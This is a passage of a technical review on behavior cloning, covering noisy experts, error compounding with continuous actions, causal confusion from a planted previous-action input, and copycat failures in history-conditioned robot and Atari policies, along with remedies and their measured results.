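Cloning still copies this noisy expert well, but matching the clean policy behind it is harder. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed grows like $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, which becomes exponential in the length of the task once $\eta$ is much larger than $1/T$. This is because a slip changes everything after it, so a late stage of the correct path appears only in runs with no earlier slips. If the expert slips once per 100 steps on average, 37% of runs have no slips after 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 has none after 1,000. The same worst-case growth applies to every method that learns from recordings alone, even if the learner knows exactly what the noise looks like.

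If the learner can query the noisy expert about states from its own rollouts, the amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with $T$. A bad answer then affects only one label, not the rest of the rollout, and the learner can average over many labels. Sriraman and colleagues' algorithm, NAIL, resembles on-policy distillation. The main difference in their experiments is that the student always generates its most likely next token, so random sampling adds no mistakes to the text the teacher scores.

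NAIL was first tested on adding 31 numbers modulo 7 with written intermediate steps. When the expert made no errors, most methods succeeded, and fine-tuning learned fastest. In a second version, the expert had a 20% chance of error at each token, and everything after its first error was random. NAIL still reached perfect accuracy, while fine-tuning and standard on-policy distillation had learned nothing after more than a million interactions. On GSM8K, the teacher's sampling was made more random until its accuracy fell from 60% to 0%, and only one of the two versions of NAIL then learned anything. Both kinds of noise were deliberately severe, close to the worst case in the theory, whereas human demonstrators usually notice and correct some of their mistakes.

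The two 2026 papers disagree about whether on-policy distillation beats fine-tuning when the teacher and student have the same architecture. Sriraman and colleagues cite earlier work in which it still did, and they offer noise as the explanation. Zhang and colleagues found no advantage. Differences in the teachers' reliability could explain both results, and the addition experiment fits this, but neither paper compares the two setups directly.

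### Continuous actions

The bounds so far depend on how often the learner's action differs from the expert's. That makes sense for choosing a word or a chess move, but a predicted steering angle almost never equals the expert's angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that even when a learner can reduce its average error to about $1/n$ with $n$ noiseless samples, its probability of an exact match can remain zero. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is then 1, and neither the classical bound nor the Hellinger bound for deterministic experts gives a useful guarantee. One can round the actions to a grid, but the rounding errors can grow during a rollout.

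They prove that this growth can be exponential even in a *stable* system, where the effect of any single disturbance dies away quickly. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the size of the error that a good learner makes on the expert's states after $n$ demonstrations. There are tasks with smooth, deterministic experts where every smooth, deterministic learner that acts only on the current state has an error in rollouts of at least

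$$c\,\min\{1.05^T\varepsilon_n,\; b\}$$

where $c$ is a constant and the cap $b$ depends on how sharply the policy can change with the state. An error that grows by 5% a step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

The proof relies on an ambiguity like that of the dashboard lamp, which could be either a brake indicator or a collision warning. There are two possible systems, and the demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell which one produced them. Each system has an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate neither expert. A smooth policy that imitates well destabilizes one of the two systems. A learner that knew how the system responds to actions could avoid this by considering only policies that keep it stable, but cloning doesn't learn how the system responds.

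In a simulation of such a system, cloning with squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy did better, and it improved further when it committed to four or eight actions at a time, a practice called *action chunking*. The diffusion policy helped even though the expert had only one way of doing the task, whereas engineers usually justify such policies by their ability to represent several. The exponential result is a worst case. In Foster and colleagues' Walker2d experiments, which also had continuous actions, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run.

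Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning avoids the exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert's corrections keep the system stable. If the demonstrations lack this spread and the system may be unstable without control, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in the worst case, whatever kind of policy it uses.

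## Experiments that add the previous action to the input

The previous action is usually a good guide to the next one. A driver who is braking now, for example, was probably braking a tenth of a second ago. In a rollout, though, the previous action is the learner's own, so a policy that relies on it can get stuck repeating the same action, like the car that keeps braking because its brake light is on. To test for this, experimenters can add the previous action to the inputs of a task that cloning otherwise handles well and see whether performance drops. De Haan and colleagues did this in 2019, and later studies have reused their setup.

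### Five tasks with and without the extra input

The tasks were MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games *Pong*, *Enduro* and *UpNDown*. The experts were policies trained on each task by reinforcement learning. In the Atari games, the learner's input included two consecutive frames.

Each task came in two versions. In the "confounded" version, the learner also received the expert's previous action. For MountainCar and Hopper, this was an extra number in the list of state variables, and nothing marked it as different from the others. For the games, it was a small white digit in the lower left corner of the screen. In the "original" version, random noise replaced the extra number, and the game images had no digit. The networks had the same architecture in both versions and trained on the same demonstrations.

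Held-out error was close to zero in both versions, but rewards differed. With more demonstrations, the original policies approached the expert's reward. The confounded policies needed many more demonstrations to approach it, or never did. In *Pong*, the confounded policy predicted held-out actions better than the original policy but earned less reward.

The two versions differed only in the added input, so that input must have caused the drop. On some tasks, more demonstrations closed the gap, which fits the statistical account of Spencer and colleagues. They found that the same input did no harm in MountainCar with 25 demonstrations. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the amount of data and the details of training.

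### One network for every subset of inputs

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find out which inputs the policy should use. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ possible subsets, too many to train a network for each, so a single network learns to act on all of them. Let $G$ be a list of $n$ zeros and ones, with a 1 for every input the policy may use. At each training step, the program draws $G$ by tossing a coin for each input, sets the excluded inputs to zero, and adjusts the network's parameters $\phi$ to reduce

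$$\mathbb{E}_G\bigl[\ell\bigl(f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G]),\, A\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and $\ell$ is the usual cloning loss. The network also receives $G$ itself, so it can tell an excluded input from one whose value happens to be zero. Fixing $G$ after training gives a policy $\pi_G$ that uses only the chosen inputs.

The demonstrations cannot show which subset is best, because policies that use the previous action predict the expert well. The second stage therefore collects new evidence. In *policy execution* mode, the program picks a subset, lets $\pi_G$ act for a whole run, and records the total reward $R_G$. It then fits a linear score to all the runs so far and uses the score to pick the next subset:

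$$R_G \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^n w_i G_i, \qquad P(G_i = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w_i/\tau}}$$

Inputs that tend to raise the reward get positive weights, and the program includes them more often. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the program favors them. At the end, the program keeps the inputs with positive weights. With 30 inputs, it estimates 31 numbers instead of testing a billion subsets.

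The confounded version of MountainCar has three inputs: two state variables and the previous action. The reward is minus the number of steps taken. Suppose a policy that uses both state variables takes 110 steps without the previous action and 160 with it, and a policy that uses any other subset runs out of time at 200. After one run with each of the eight subsets, the fitted weights are 32.5 for each state variable and −12.5 for the previous action. With $\tau = 10$, the program then includes each state variable in 96% of runs and the previous action in 22%. It picks the best subset in 72% of runs, up from one in eight. The linear score assumes that each input adds the same amount to the reward regardless of which others are included. This is false even here, but the final choice depends only on the signs of the weights.

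*Expert query* mode needs no reward. The program runs a mixture of all the policies, collects the states they reach, and measures how much the policies disagree in each state:

$$D(X) = \mathbb{E}_G\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_G(X)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{mix}}(X)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The method queries the expert only about the states where the policies disagree most, because a state where they all choose the same action doesn't help distinguish them. It then scores each subset by how closely its policy matches the expert's answers. DAgger queries the expert in a similar way but uses the answers to retrain the policy. This method needs far fewer answers because it uses them only to select among existing policies.

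### Results against dropout, DAgger and GAIL

In MountainCar and Hopper, policy execution came close to the original version's reward after tens of runs. In both tasks, the selected subset included every true cause and left out the previous action.

The games needed an extra step because a single pixel is not a meaningful cause. De Haan and colleagues first compressed each image with a β-VAE, a network that reduces an image to a short list of numbers, reconstructs the image from them, and tends to give each number a separate meaning. They used 30 numbers for *Pong* and *Enduro* and 50 for *UpNDown*. Compression alone lowered the reward somewhat. The search recovered the full reward of policies that used compressed images without the digit in *Pong* and *UpNDown*, and part of it in *Enduro*. To see what the search had excluded in *Pong*, the researchers replaced the excluded numbers with random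 values and reconstructed the image. The digit changed or became unreadable, while the ball and paddles stayed the same. When they did this with a random subset of the same size, the ball and paddles changed too.

One alternative is to train the same network and then switch on all of its inputs. This amounts to *dropout*, a standard technique that randomly hides inputs during training. Dropout helped in MountainCar and Hopper, but less than the search did. Among the games, it helped only in *UpNDown*. DAgger needed hundreds of expert answers to reach a good reward in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. Expert query mode closed part of the gap in both tasks with far fewer answers.

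Expert queries did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. A *Pong* player can match the expert on nearly every frame and still miss the ball.

Adding the previous action to the input did not seem to harm *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), whose training curves showed no significant difference. GAIL trains a second network to distinguish the learner's rollouts from the expert's runs, and rewards the learner for rollouts that this network classifies as the expert's. A likely reason for the result is that GAIL compares behavior in rollouts, where a policy that keeps repeating its previous action behaves very differently from the expert. On Hopper, GAIL performed as well as the policy execution search and better than the expert queries, but it needed about 1,500 runs, while the search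 needed tens.

The evidence for this immunity comes only from Hopper, because standard versions of GAIL could not handle MountainCar's discrete actions and GAIL never did better than chance on the Atari games. Adding the previous action to the input is also a fairly mild test, since the learner still sees everything the expert used.

### When inputs mix causes and nuisances

Searching over subsets of the inputs helps only if some subset contains the causes without the nuisance variable. De Haan and colleagues tested this by applying a fixed random rotation to MountainCar's three inputs, which made each new input a weighted mixture of the two state variables and the previous action. The rotation loses no information, but excluding any one of the new inputs removes part of the true state. After 30 runs of policy execution, the reward was −145, versus −137 for the unrotated inputs. After 20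 expert queries, it was −165, versus −140.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, argue that separated inputs are unnecessary. They added the subset search to ACT, a policy that predicts a robot's next 100 actions from a camera image and the positions of its joints. The list to search had 153,600 image features, and no one had tried to separate their meanings. Two simulated arms had to pass a red cube from one to the other. Six other cubes lay on the table during training, and the researchers removed them for the test:

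| Policy | Success with the six cubes | Success without them |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| ACT with subset search | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Same network, random subset | – | 0.48 |
| Same network, all features | – | 0.02 |

The search clearly made the policy more robust, but random masking during training may explain some of the gain, since even a random subset of features did better than ACT. Using every feature probably failed because the network had trained with about half of them masked. Plain ACT reached 0.91 when the number, positions and colors of the extra cubes varied during training, but this required new demonstrations.

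The experiment may not test causal confusion. The six cubes kept the same color and position throughout training, and an input that never changes cannot help to predict the expert's actions. ACT may have failed simply because it had never seen the table without the cubes. The theoretical argument is also weaker than it appears. Chen and colleagues prove that the causes of an action determine it through a unique equation. This result holds whenever the action is not its own cause. It therefore also holds for the rotated MountainCar inputs, where no subset of the inputs separates the causes from the previous action.

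In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) find a planted variable without using rewards or expert answers. Their method relies instead on the engineer's ability to choose where each demonstration starts. In CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the planted variable was a square that changed from green to red with the previous action. In Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, it was a red dot whose position showed the two previous torques.

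The experimenters set the starting state at random. At the first step, anything the expert responds to should vary with some part of that state, while the square should not, because no action has yet linked it to the cart or pole. The algorithm keeps a number in the compressed image if some state variable is statistically related both to that number and to one of the expert's first few actions, and masks it otherwise. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and under the paper's assumptions, the algorithm never masks a true cause.

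In CartPole, the algorithm masked only the number that encoded the square, and the resulting policy did about as well as one whose designers had covered the square by hand. In Reacher, the algorithm did much better than plain cloning but not as well as covering the dot, probably because the β-VAE had not fully separated the dot from the rest of the image. The method needs new demonstrations from chosen starting states and a record of the true state at the start of each one, but it doesn't need expert queries, rewards or a causal graph.

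### Hiding whole objects during training

In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) introduced OREO, a method that uses only the recorded demonstrations. OREO randomly hides whole objects from the policy during training so that it cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. Ordinary dropout hides scattered units of the network, and the remaining units may still reveal the digit that shows the previous action.

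OREO first trains a *VQ-VAE*, a network that divides an image into a grid and describes each cell with one of 512 learned codes. Cells that look alike tend to receive the same or similar codes, so the paddles in *Pong* might share one code and the background another. Then, for each training image, the program tosses a coin for each code and blanks out every cell whose code loses. The policy has to predict the expert's action from what is left:

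$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi\bigl(a \mid f(s) \odot M\bigr)$$

Here $f(s)$ is the policy network's own grid of image features, and the mask $M$ is 0 in the blanked cells and 1 elsewhere. The mask is removed when the policy plays.

Park and colleagues tested OREO on 27 Atari games with and without a digit for the previous action. The demonstrations came from another program's play, and each policy saw a single frame. Scores are on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player:

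| Method | Mean score with digit | Mean score without digit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 73.2% | 82.0% |
| De Haan's method without the search runs | 71.7% | 85.4% |
| Dropout | 79.0% | 91.5% |
| DropBlock (hides square patches of features) | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| OREO | 105.6% | 114.9% |

A few games with very high scores dominate these means. The median for the games with the digit rose only from 44.1% with plain cloning to 51.2% with OREO.

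OREO improved the mean by 32 points with the planted digit and by 33 points without it, so little of the gain comes from handling the digit. Park and colleagues attribute the improvement on the unaltered games to better handling of nuisance variables already in those games, such as the score display in *Pong*. A policy trained on normal images played poorly whether or not the researchers covered the score, while a policy trained with the score covered played well in both cases. But hiding parts of an image is a common way to reduce overfitting of any kind, and the averages do not distinguish this benefit from a causal one.

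Adding the digit lowered scores less than the 2019 results would suggest. Plain cloning scored lower with it in 18 of the 27 games, but higher in eight, including *Enduro* and *UpNDown*. In *Pong*, the score fell only from 3.7 to 3.2. The two studies used different demonstrations and numbers of frames, so the contrast has no single explanation.

Park and colleagues also reran de Haan's method with 100 search runs. It improved slightly but stayed behind OREO in most of the six games tested. They reimplemented the method themselves because the published code covered only MountainCar, and they had to change how the β-VAE was trained before the policy could predict actions better than chance. GAIL again scored close to zero in most games, even after 20 million steps of practice.

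They also tried OREO on CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with 150 demonstrations and no planted variable. The table gives the share of successful trips:

| Driving task | Plain cloning | Dropout | OREO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 75.0% | 82.0% | 87.0% |
| One turn | 43.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% |
| Navigation | 16.9% | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| Navigation with moving obstacles | 18.0% | 26.0% | 30.0% |

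OREO did best on all four tasks, but ordinary dropout gave more than half of the improvement on each of them.

### Using the expert's gaze

Demonstrators usually look at what they are responding to, and an eye tracker can record their gaze. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses this record to get information about causes that the actions alone do not contain. The method assumes that the expert would look at the same places if only the nuisance variables changed.

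For each frame, the program builds a map of the screen that is bright around the points where the expert looked. It includes points from nearby frames, both earlier and later, with less weight the further away they are in time. In the Atari experiments, each frame of distance multiplied the weight by 0.7, so a glance five frames away counted for about 17% as much as a current one. The program compares this map with a second one, which shows where the policy network's last image-processing layer is most active. Training minimizes

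$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cloning}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gaze}}$$

where the second term is the average squared difference between the maps and $\lambda$ sets its importance. The policy needs no eye tracker when it acts.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded people playing 15 Atari games for a total of 1,160 minutes. With these demonstrations, the planted digit lowered plain cloning's score in every game, by amounts ranging from 1% in *Freeway* to 64% in *DemonAttack*, with a median of about 26%. People may hold the same action for longer than a trained program does, which would make the digit a better predictor of the next action, but the study did not test this.

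The next table shows the average improvement over plain cloning on the same version of the games. GMD is an earlier method that uses gaze to decide which image features dropout should hide:

| Method | Without digit | With digit |
|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GMD | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GMD and GABRIL together | 22.7% | 32.7% |

The improvement from gaze roughly doubles when the digit is present, while OREO's does not grow. This is good evidence that gaze helps with the planted digit in particular. Removing the digit still usually works better than adding gaze. In 11 of the 15 games, plain cloning without the digit scored higher than GABRIL with the digit.

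GABRIL might help only because it makes the network concentrate on a small part of the image. *GazeAct* (2026) tested this explanation on robot manipulation by replacing human gaze with artificial targets, such as the center of the image or its most eye-catching parts. The artificial targets helped on some tasks, but human gaze gave the highest success on every task.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 200 driving demonstrations in CARLA, again with no planted variable. GABRIL improved on plain cloning by 8.2% on routes in the demonstrations and by 8.5% on new ones. The researchers chose the ten driving tasks that seemed most likely to produce causal confusion, so the gain on ordinary driving could be smaller. They also note that GABRIL was not designed for the copycat problem. A policy that ignores a corner of the screen can't use a digit displayed there, but if it sees several frames,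 it can still work out the previous action from how the scene moves.

### Previous actions that engineers add on purpose

Adding the previous action to the input can show that causal confusion happens and what caused it, because the added input is the only difference between the two versions. But we can't use it to estimate how often cloned policies fail this way in practice, because the experimenter chose an input that predicts the expert well and that the learner's own behavior will disrupt. Other inputs may have neither property. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their remedy only in simplified, synthetic settings.

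Some engineers give policies their previous actions as input. The robots in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) plan a short sequence of movements at a time, and each new plan takes the most recently executed actions as an input. This makes the motion smoother where one plan meets the next, but the policies tended to continue the movement they had begun and partly ignore the camera. Giving the same trained policy fewer of its recent actions made it better at folding T-shirts, though its motion was less smooth.

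*Cortex* (2026), which describes a policy cloned from people playing the shooter *Quake*, reports that giving the network the previously held keys made prediction "easy to shortcut". The paper claims this only for its simple way of adding the keys. It also mentions P2P, another game-playing system, which was trained on past actions together with examples of corrections. A policy may therefore be able to use its past actions safely if the training data show how to recover from mistakes.

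The clearest measurement of copying comes from a drone study, *Aero-VPA* (2026). In the expert flights used for training, each velocity command was within about 0.02 meters per second of the one before, so copying the previous command gave almost perfect predictions. The researchers tested for copying by replacing one input at a time with the same input from a different moment and measuring how much the policy's command changed. The correct commands at the two moments typically differed by 1.13 meters per second. In two policies trained with DAgger, replacing the previous command changed the output by 0.96 and 0.93 meters per second, while replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by no more than 0.02. The test used frames from the expert's flights, where copying is nearly always right, so it shows which input the policies relied on there but not how well they flew on their own.

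## Experiments with policies that see past observations

A single camera frame doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving, and a picture of a bowl doesn't show how many scoops a robot has already put into it. The obvious remedy is to give the policy the last $H$ observations instead of only the current one:

$$\tilde o_t = (o_t, o_{t-1}, \dots, o_{t-H+1})$$

Older frames supply some of the information missing from the current one, but they also reveal what the expert has just done. If nothing in the picture has moved between two frames, the driver was probably holding the brake. The policy can therefore infer the previous action from the frames, without researchers adding it to the input as they did in the previous section's experiments.

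### The copycat problem

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. If 0 stands for the brake and 1 for the throttle, the driver's actions are

$$0, 0, \dots, 0, 1, 1, \dots, 1$$

Suppose the recording contains 100 decisions and the driver switches from brake to throttle once. A policy that repeats the previous action gets the other 99 decisions right, and it does just as well on held-out recordings of the same kind. But in a rollout, it starts with the brake on and keeps braking, so the car never moves.

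This is the *copycat problem*, in which the policy recovers the previous action from its inputs and repeats it. Wen and colleagues expect it when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the previous action is easy to recover from the observation history. A policy that based its actions on the light would be right all 100 times, but only one training example in 100 favors this over copying.

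The problem would explain a result from several earlier studies, some on driving. Policies that saw one frame performed better than policies that saw several, even though the extra frames improved predictions on held-out demonstrations.

### Repetition in two-frame policies

Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six robot tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning with access to the robot's full state. The learners saw only the joint positions at the current and previous steps, and had to infer velocities from the difference.

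To measure copying, the researchers trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, once on the expert's runs and once on the clone's rollouts. A clone that repeats itself more than the expert does should be easier to predict. In Hopper, the mean squared error was 8.60 thousandths for the expert and 1.07 thousandths for the clone. The clone was easier to predict in all six tasks, and the more its predictability exceeded the expert's, the less of the expert's reward it tended to earn. Four of the tasks illustrate this:

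| Task | Prediction error, expert | Prediction error, clone | Ratio | Clone's reward as share of expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.0981 | 0.0297 | 3.3 | 61% |
| Walker2d | 0.0247 | 0.0046 | 5.4 | 24% |
| Hopper | 0.0086 | 0.0011 | 8.0 | 16% |
| Humanoid | 0.693 | 0.018 | 38.5 | 11% |

In one Walker2d rollout, the robot kept its right knee straight when it needed to bend it, and fell over. Some HalfCheetah clones never moved.

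The link to reward is suggestive, but a robot that has stalled for some other reason also produces predictable actions. Part of the shortfall may come from missing information, since the experts had access to velocities and external forces that the learners did not. Two-frame policies still got higher rewards than single-frame policies in five of the six tasks, and in HalfCheetah the reward rose from −38 to 820. Copying seems to have reduced the benefit of the second frame without eliminating it.

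### Hiding only part of the previous action

Wen and colleagues try to prevent the policy from copying the previous action by removing information about that action from the policy's encoding of the frames. An encoder $E$ turns the frames into a list of numbers, $e_t$, and a decoder $F$ turns that list into an action. A third network, the *adversary* $D$, learns to recover the previous action from $e_t$, while the encoder learns to make this difficult.

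Training the encoder to hide everything about the previous action would penalize it for encoding the correct next action, because the two actions are usually the same. If a driver repeats the previous action 95% of the time, the adversary can guess the previous action with 95% accuracy from an encoding that contains only the correct next action.

The solution is to give the adversary the next action as well, making it a *target-conditioned adversary*. It can then predict the previous action with 95% accuracy without the encoding, and an encoding that contains only the next action can't improve on this. An encoding that also contains the previous action raises the accuracy to 100%, and training penalizes the encoder for that difference. In terms of entropy, the encoder maximizes $H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t)$ instead of $H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t)$. This removes only the information about the previous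 action that the next action doesn't share.

The full objective is

$$\min_{E,F}\,\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(F(e_t), a_t\bigr) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\bigr) - \alpha\,\ell\bigl(D(\mu_t, a_t), a_{t-1}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The first term is the usual cloning loss. The second is an *information bottleneck*, which adds noise to the encoding and penalizes the encoder for each bit it passes on. The third rewards the encoder when the adversary, which receives the noiseless encoding $\mu_t$, makes errors. This term can also penalize useful information. For example, a car's speed gives information about the last action even when the next action is known, but the driver needs to know the speed. The weights $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ therefore have to balance removing information about the last action against keeping information the policy needs.

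In Hopper, the adversary alone raised the reward from 293 to 683, and adding the bottleneck raised it to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. Held-out error also rose, from 0.89 thousandths for the plain clone to 9.48 thousandths for the policy trained with the adversary, so the policy with about ten times the error earned more than twice the reward. Training with an adversary that wasn't given the next action led to an even higher error, 14.62 thousandths, and a lower reward than training with the target-conditioned adversary.

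In HalfCheetah, the bottleneck alone did as well as the full method, so some of the improvement has little to do with the previous action specifically. DAgger with 1,000 expert answers usually did better than the full method. The gains on tasks with camera images were not yet significant.

### Policies that depend too little on the past

Many robot policies now use diffusion to generate actions from random noise. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar predictability test to these policies on three simulated manipulation tasks. They divided the error in predicting the expert's actions from earlier ones by the same error for the policy, so a ratio above 1 suggests that the policy copies its past actions. The ratio was above 1 for policies trained by regression, which output a single best guess, but roughly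 between 0.01 and 0.1 for diffusion policies. Although the diffusion policies received 16 steps of history, their actions depended much less on earlier actions than the expert's did.

Torne and colleagues therefore trained policies to predict past actions together with future ones:

$$\hat a_{t-k:t+h} = \pi_\theta(o_{t-k:t})$$

The robot has already carried out the actions before $t$, so it doesn't need to predict them for control. But the network can predict them only if it keeps track of how the robot has been moving. The researchers call predicting these actions *past-token prediction*. During use, the policy can also generate several candidate sequences and choose the one whose past actions best match what the robot did. This added about 5% to the success rate on difficult tasks.

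The table gives success rates on six simulated tasks. The last two were designed to require memory. In one, a robot arm must put a block back where it found it. In the other, it must place a square nut on a peg and remove it twice before leaving it on the peg.

| Task | Diffusion, two frames | Diffusion, long history | Diffusion, long history with past-token prediction | Regression, two frames | Regression, long history |
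|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 67% | 59% | 62% | 64% | 31% |
| Square | 79% | 17% | 89% | 19% | 78% |
| Tool hang | 51% | 0% | 75% | 14% | 40% |
| Transport | 60% | 0% | 67% | 48% | 51% |
| Return the block | 28% | 20% | 98% | 43% | 100% |
| Repeated square | 12% | 3% | 93% | 0% | 89% |

On four real-robot tasks that also needed memory, policies trained with past-token prediction averaged 70%, compared with 15% for policies with a short history. Adding past actions to the input helped only when the policy also had to predict them.

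This method rewards a network for keeping information that the adversary of Wen and colleagues might remove. Each approach can suit some tasks, because a past action isn't always a nuisance variable. When the robot has to return a block to its starting place, the expert's next action depends partly on where the robot moved earlier.

A high predictability ratio doesn't always go with poor performance. The regression policies had ratios above 1 in the tasks where the researchers measured them, yet a longer history raised their success in five of the six tasks. They also solved both memory tasks without past-token prediction. A low ratio may be a symptom of failure rather than its cause, since a robot that moves erratically is hard to predict.

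Some recent policies do use their history. *WorldToken* (2026) reports that cutting the history from ten steps to one or two at test time lowered success for all 50 policies. Part of the drop came from giving the policies less history than they were trained on. When tested with one step, policies trained on one step averaged 47% success, compared with 28% for policies trained on ten.

### Predicting longer sequences of actions

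Action chunking (predicting several actions at once) may protect robot policies from copying. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, tested this with a simulated robot that had to type the password 1112134 on nine buttons, which changed places in every run. The current image doesn't show how many digits the robot has entered, and remembering the last digit is not enough, because a 1 can be followed by a 1, a 2 or a 3.

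The researchers trained one policy to predict 10 actions at a time and another to predict 50. They then trained a classifier to predict the number of buttons pressed so far from each policy's internal features. The classifier worked well on expert recordings and worse on the policy's own rollouts, deteriorating by a factor of 7.2 for the 10-action policy and 2.9 for the 50-action policy. The 10-action policy also performed far worse. The number of actions predicted made little difference when a policy received the true count as an input, so the benefit of predicting 50 came from better use of the history. The benefit didn't depend on executing all 50 actions before predicting again, since a policy that predicted 50 but executed only 10 still did much better than one trained to predict 10.

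Predicting further ahead would not obviously help at the traffic light. Nothing in the recording shows in advance when the light will change, so relying on the light can only prevent errors at the step when it changes. That step accounts for one prediction in 100 with single actions and 50 in 5,000 with chunks of 50, which is the same share. Typing a password is different, because the digits already entered determine where the arm will go next. Continuing the current movement is a good guess for the next few actions, but the fiftieth may depend on which digit comes next.

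Chunking also has benefits unrelated to copying. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that chunking can keep errors from growing exponentially even when the expert responds only to the current state and the learner sees that state in full. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) found that on 90 simulated tasks, a person's action was easiest to predict from the observation about ten steps earlier. This is consistent with Bain and Sammut's pilots, who took at least a second to react. A policy that chose one action at a time from an observation that old succeeded about as often as one that used chunks.

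In other settings, delay accounted for only part of the benefit. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an effect like averaging over many models, because a chunked policy learns to predict actions from observations of many ages. Their results don't rule out copying, though, because a policy that sees only an old observation also can't see the effect of its latest action.

### Histories missing from the demonstrations

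To help a policy keep track of how many buttons it had pressed, Sobol Mark and colleagues added a second loss that trained the image encoder to predict the true count. The predictions improved on new expert recordings, but on the policy's own rollouts, accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, not much better than guessing at random among seven possible counts. The share of buttons that the policy pressed in the right order fell from about 56% to 19%.

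They conclude that the main problem is poor *coverage*, meaning that the demonstrations contain only a small fraction of the histories a policy can encounter. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and skilled operators produce few histories that follow a mistake. The network can then learn to infer the count from features that reveal it only in expert recordings. If the operator works at a steady pace, for instance, the elapsed time might be enough to predict the count. A loss that rewards correct counts on those recordings strengthens the network's reliance on such features. The experiment used a single task, but it is good evidence that a network can learn the right quantity from the demonstrations and still fail to track it in a rollout.

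*Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a related difficulty in a much simpler task. The policy had to move a point to +1 or −1 by a given step, and it saw the goal only once, at a random earlier moment. Policies that received the full history succeeded less often as the task became longer, and their success rate seemed to level off even with more demonstrations.

Big Picture Policies, a method by Sobol Mark and colleagues, keeps only a few important past frames. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, picks out events such as a drawer opening or marshmallows dropping into a bowl. As a result, two runs with different numbers of failed grasps can give the policy nearly the same input. The table shows results on a real two-armed robot, with the stacking puzzle scored by the average share of the task completed.

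| Task | Current frame only | Evenly spaced past frames | With past-token prediction | Selected frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search six drawers for keys | 11% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows, then press a button | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Swap two mugs | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Unstack and rebuild a stack | 7% | 21% | 52% | 56% |

Policies given evenly spaced frames sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows when the gripper was empty. They seemed to be replaying a demonstration, which is more complex than repeating the last action.

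Past-token prediction helped in only two of the four tasks. Sobol Mark and colleagues suggest that it works when past movements reveal how far the task has progressed. They do in the stacking puzzle, but not when the arm has to pick up marshmallows, because it pulls away from the pile in the same way whether or not it has picked any up.

With enough demonstrations, the ordinary long-history policy solved the mug task as well as Big Picture Policies did, without any selection of frames. The first added demonstrations made it worse, perhaps because they contained more varied behavior. The eventual improvement fits the coverage explanation and Spencer and colleagues' view that many apparently causal failures come from limited data.

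### Long histories tested again

Long histories may be less harmful than these results suggest. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained nearly 200 policies while varying the history length, the amount of data and the network. With a network that could attend to each past frame separately, long histories often worked well. A transformer design close to the one used by Torne and colleagues failed on many of the same tasks. The design could therefore partly explain why long-history diffusion policies collapsed in the 2025 experiments.

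Whether a long history helped also depended on the amount of data. In one simulated task, the robot had to push a block from one of two places to the center, move away, and then push the block back to where it started. Policies with long histories did worse than policies with short ones when trained on 24 demonstrations, but better when trained on 48 or 96. When the robot could grasp the block instead of pushing it, 12 demonstrations were enough for reasonable results, probably because small errors matter less once the gripper holds the block.

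Agarwal and colleagues also measured separately how well a policy handled the block and whether it remembered where the block came from. Most failures with long histories came from pushing the block badly. When a policy returned the block to one of the two places, it usually chose the right one. This suggests that a long history can interfere with motor skill even when the policy remembers what it needs. It is weaker evidence that the policy also remembered in runs where the block reached neither place, because the measure of memory excludes those runs.

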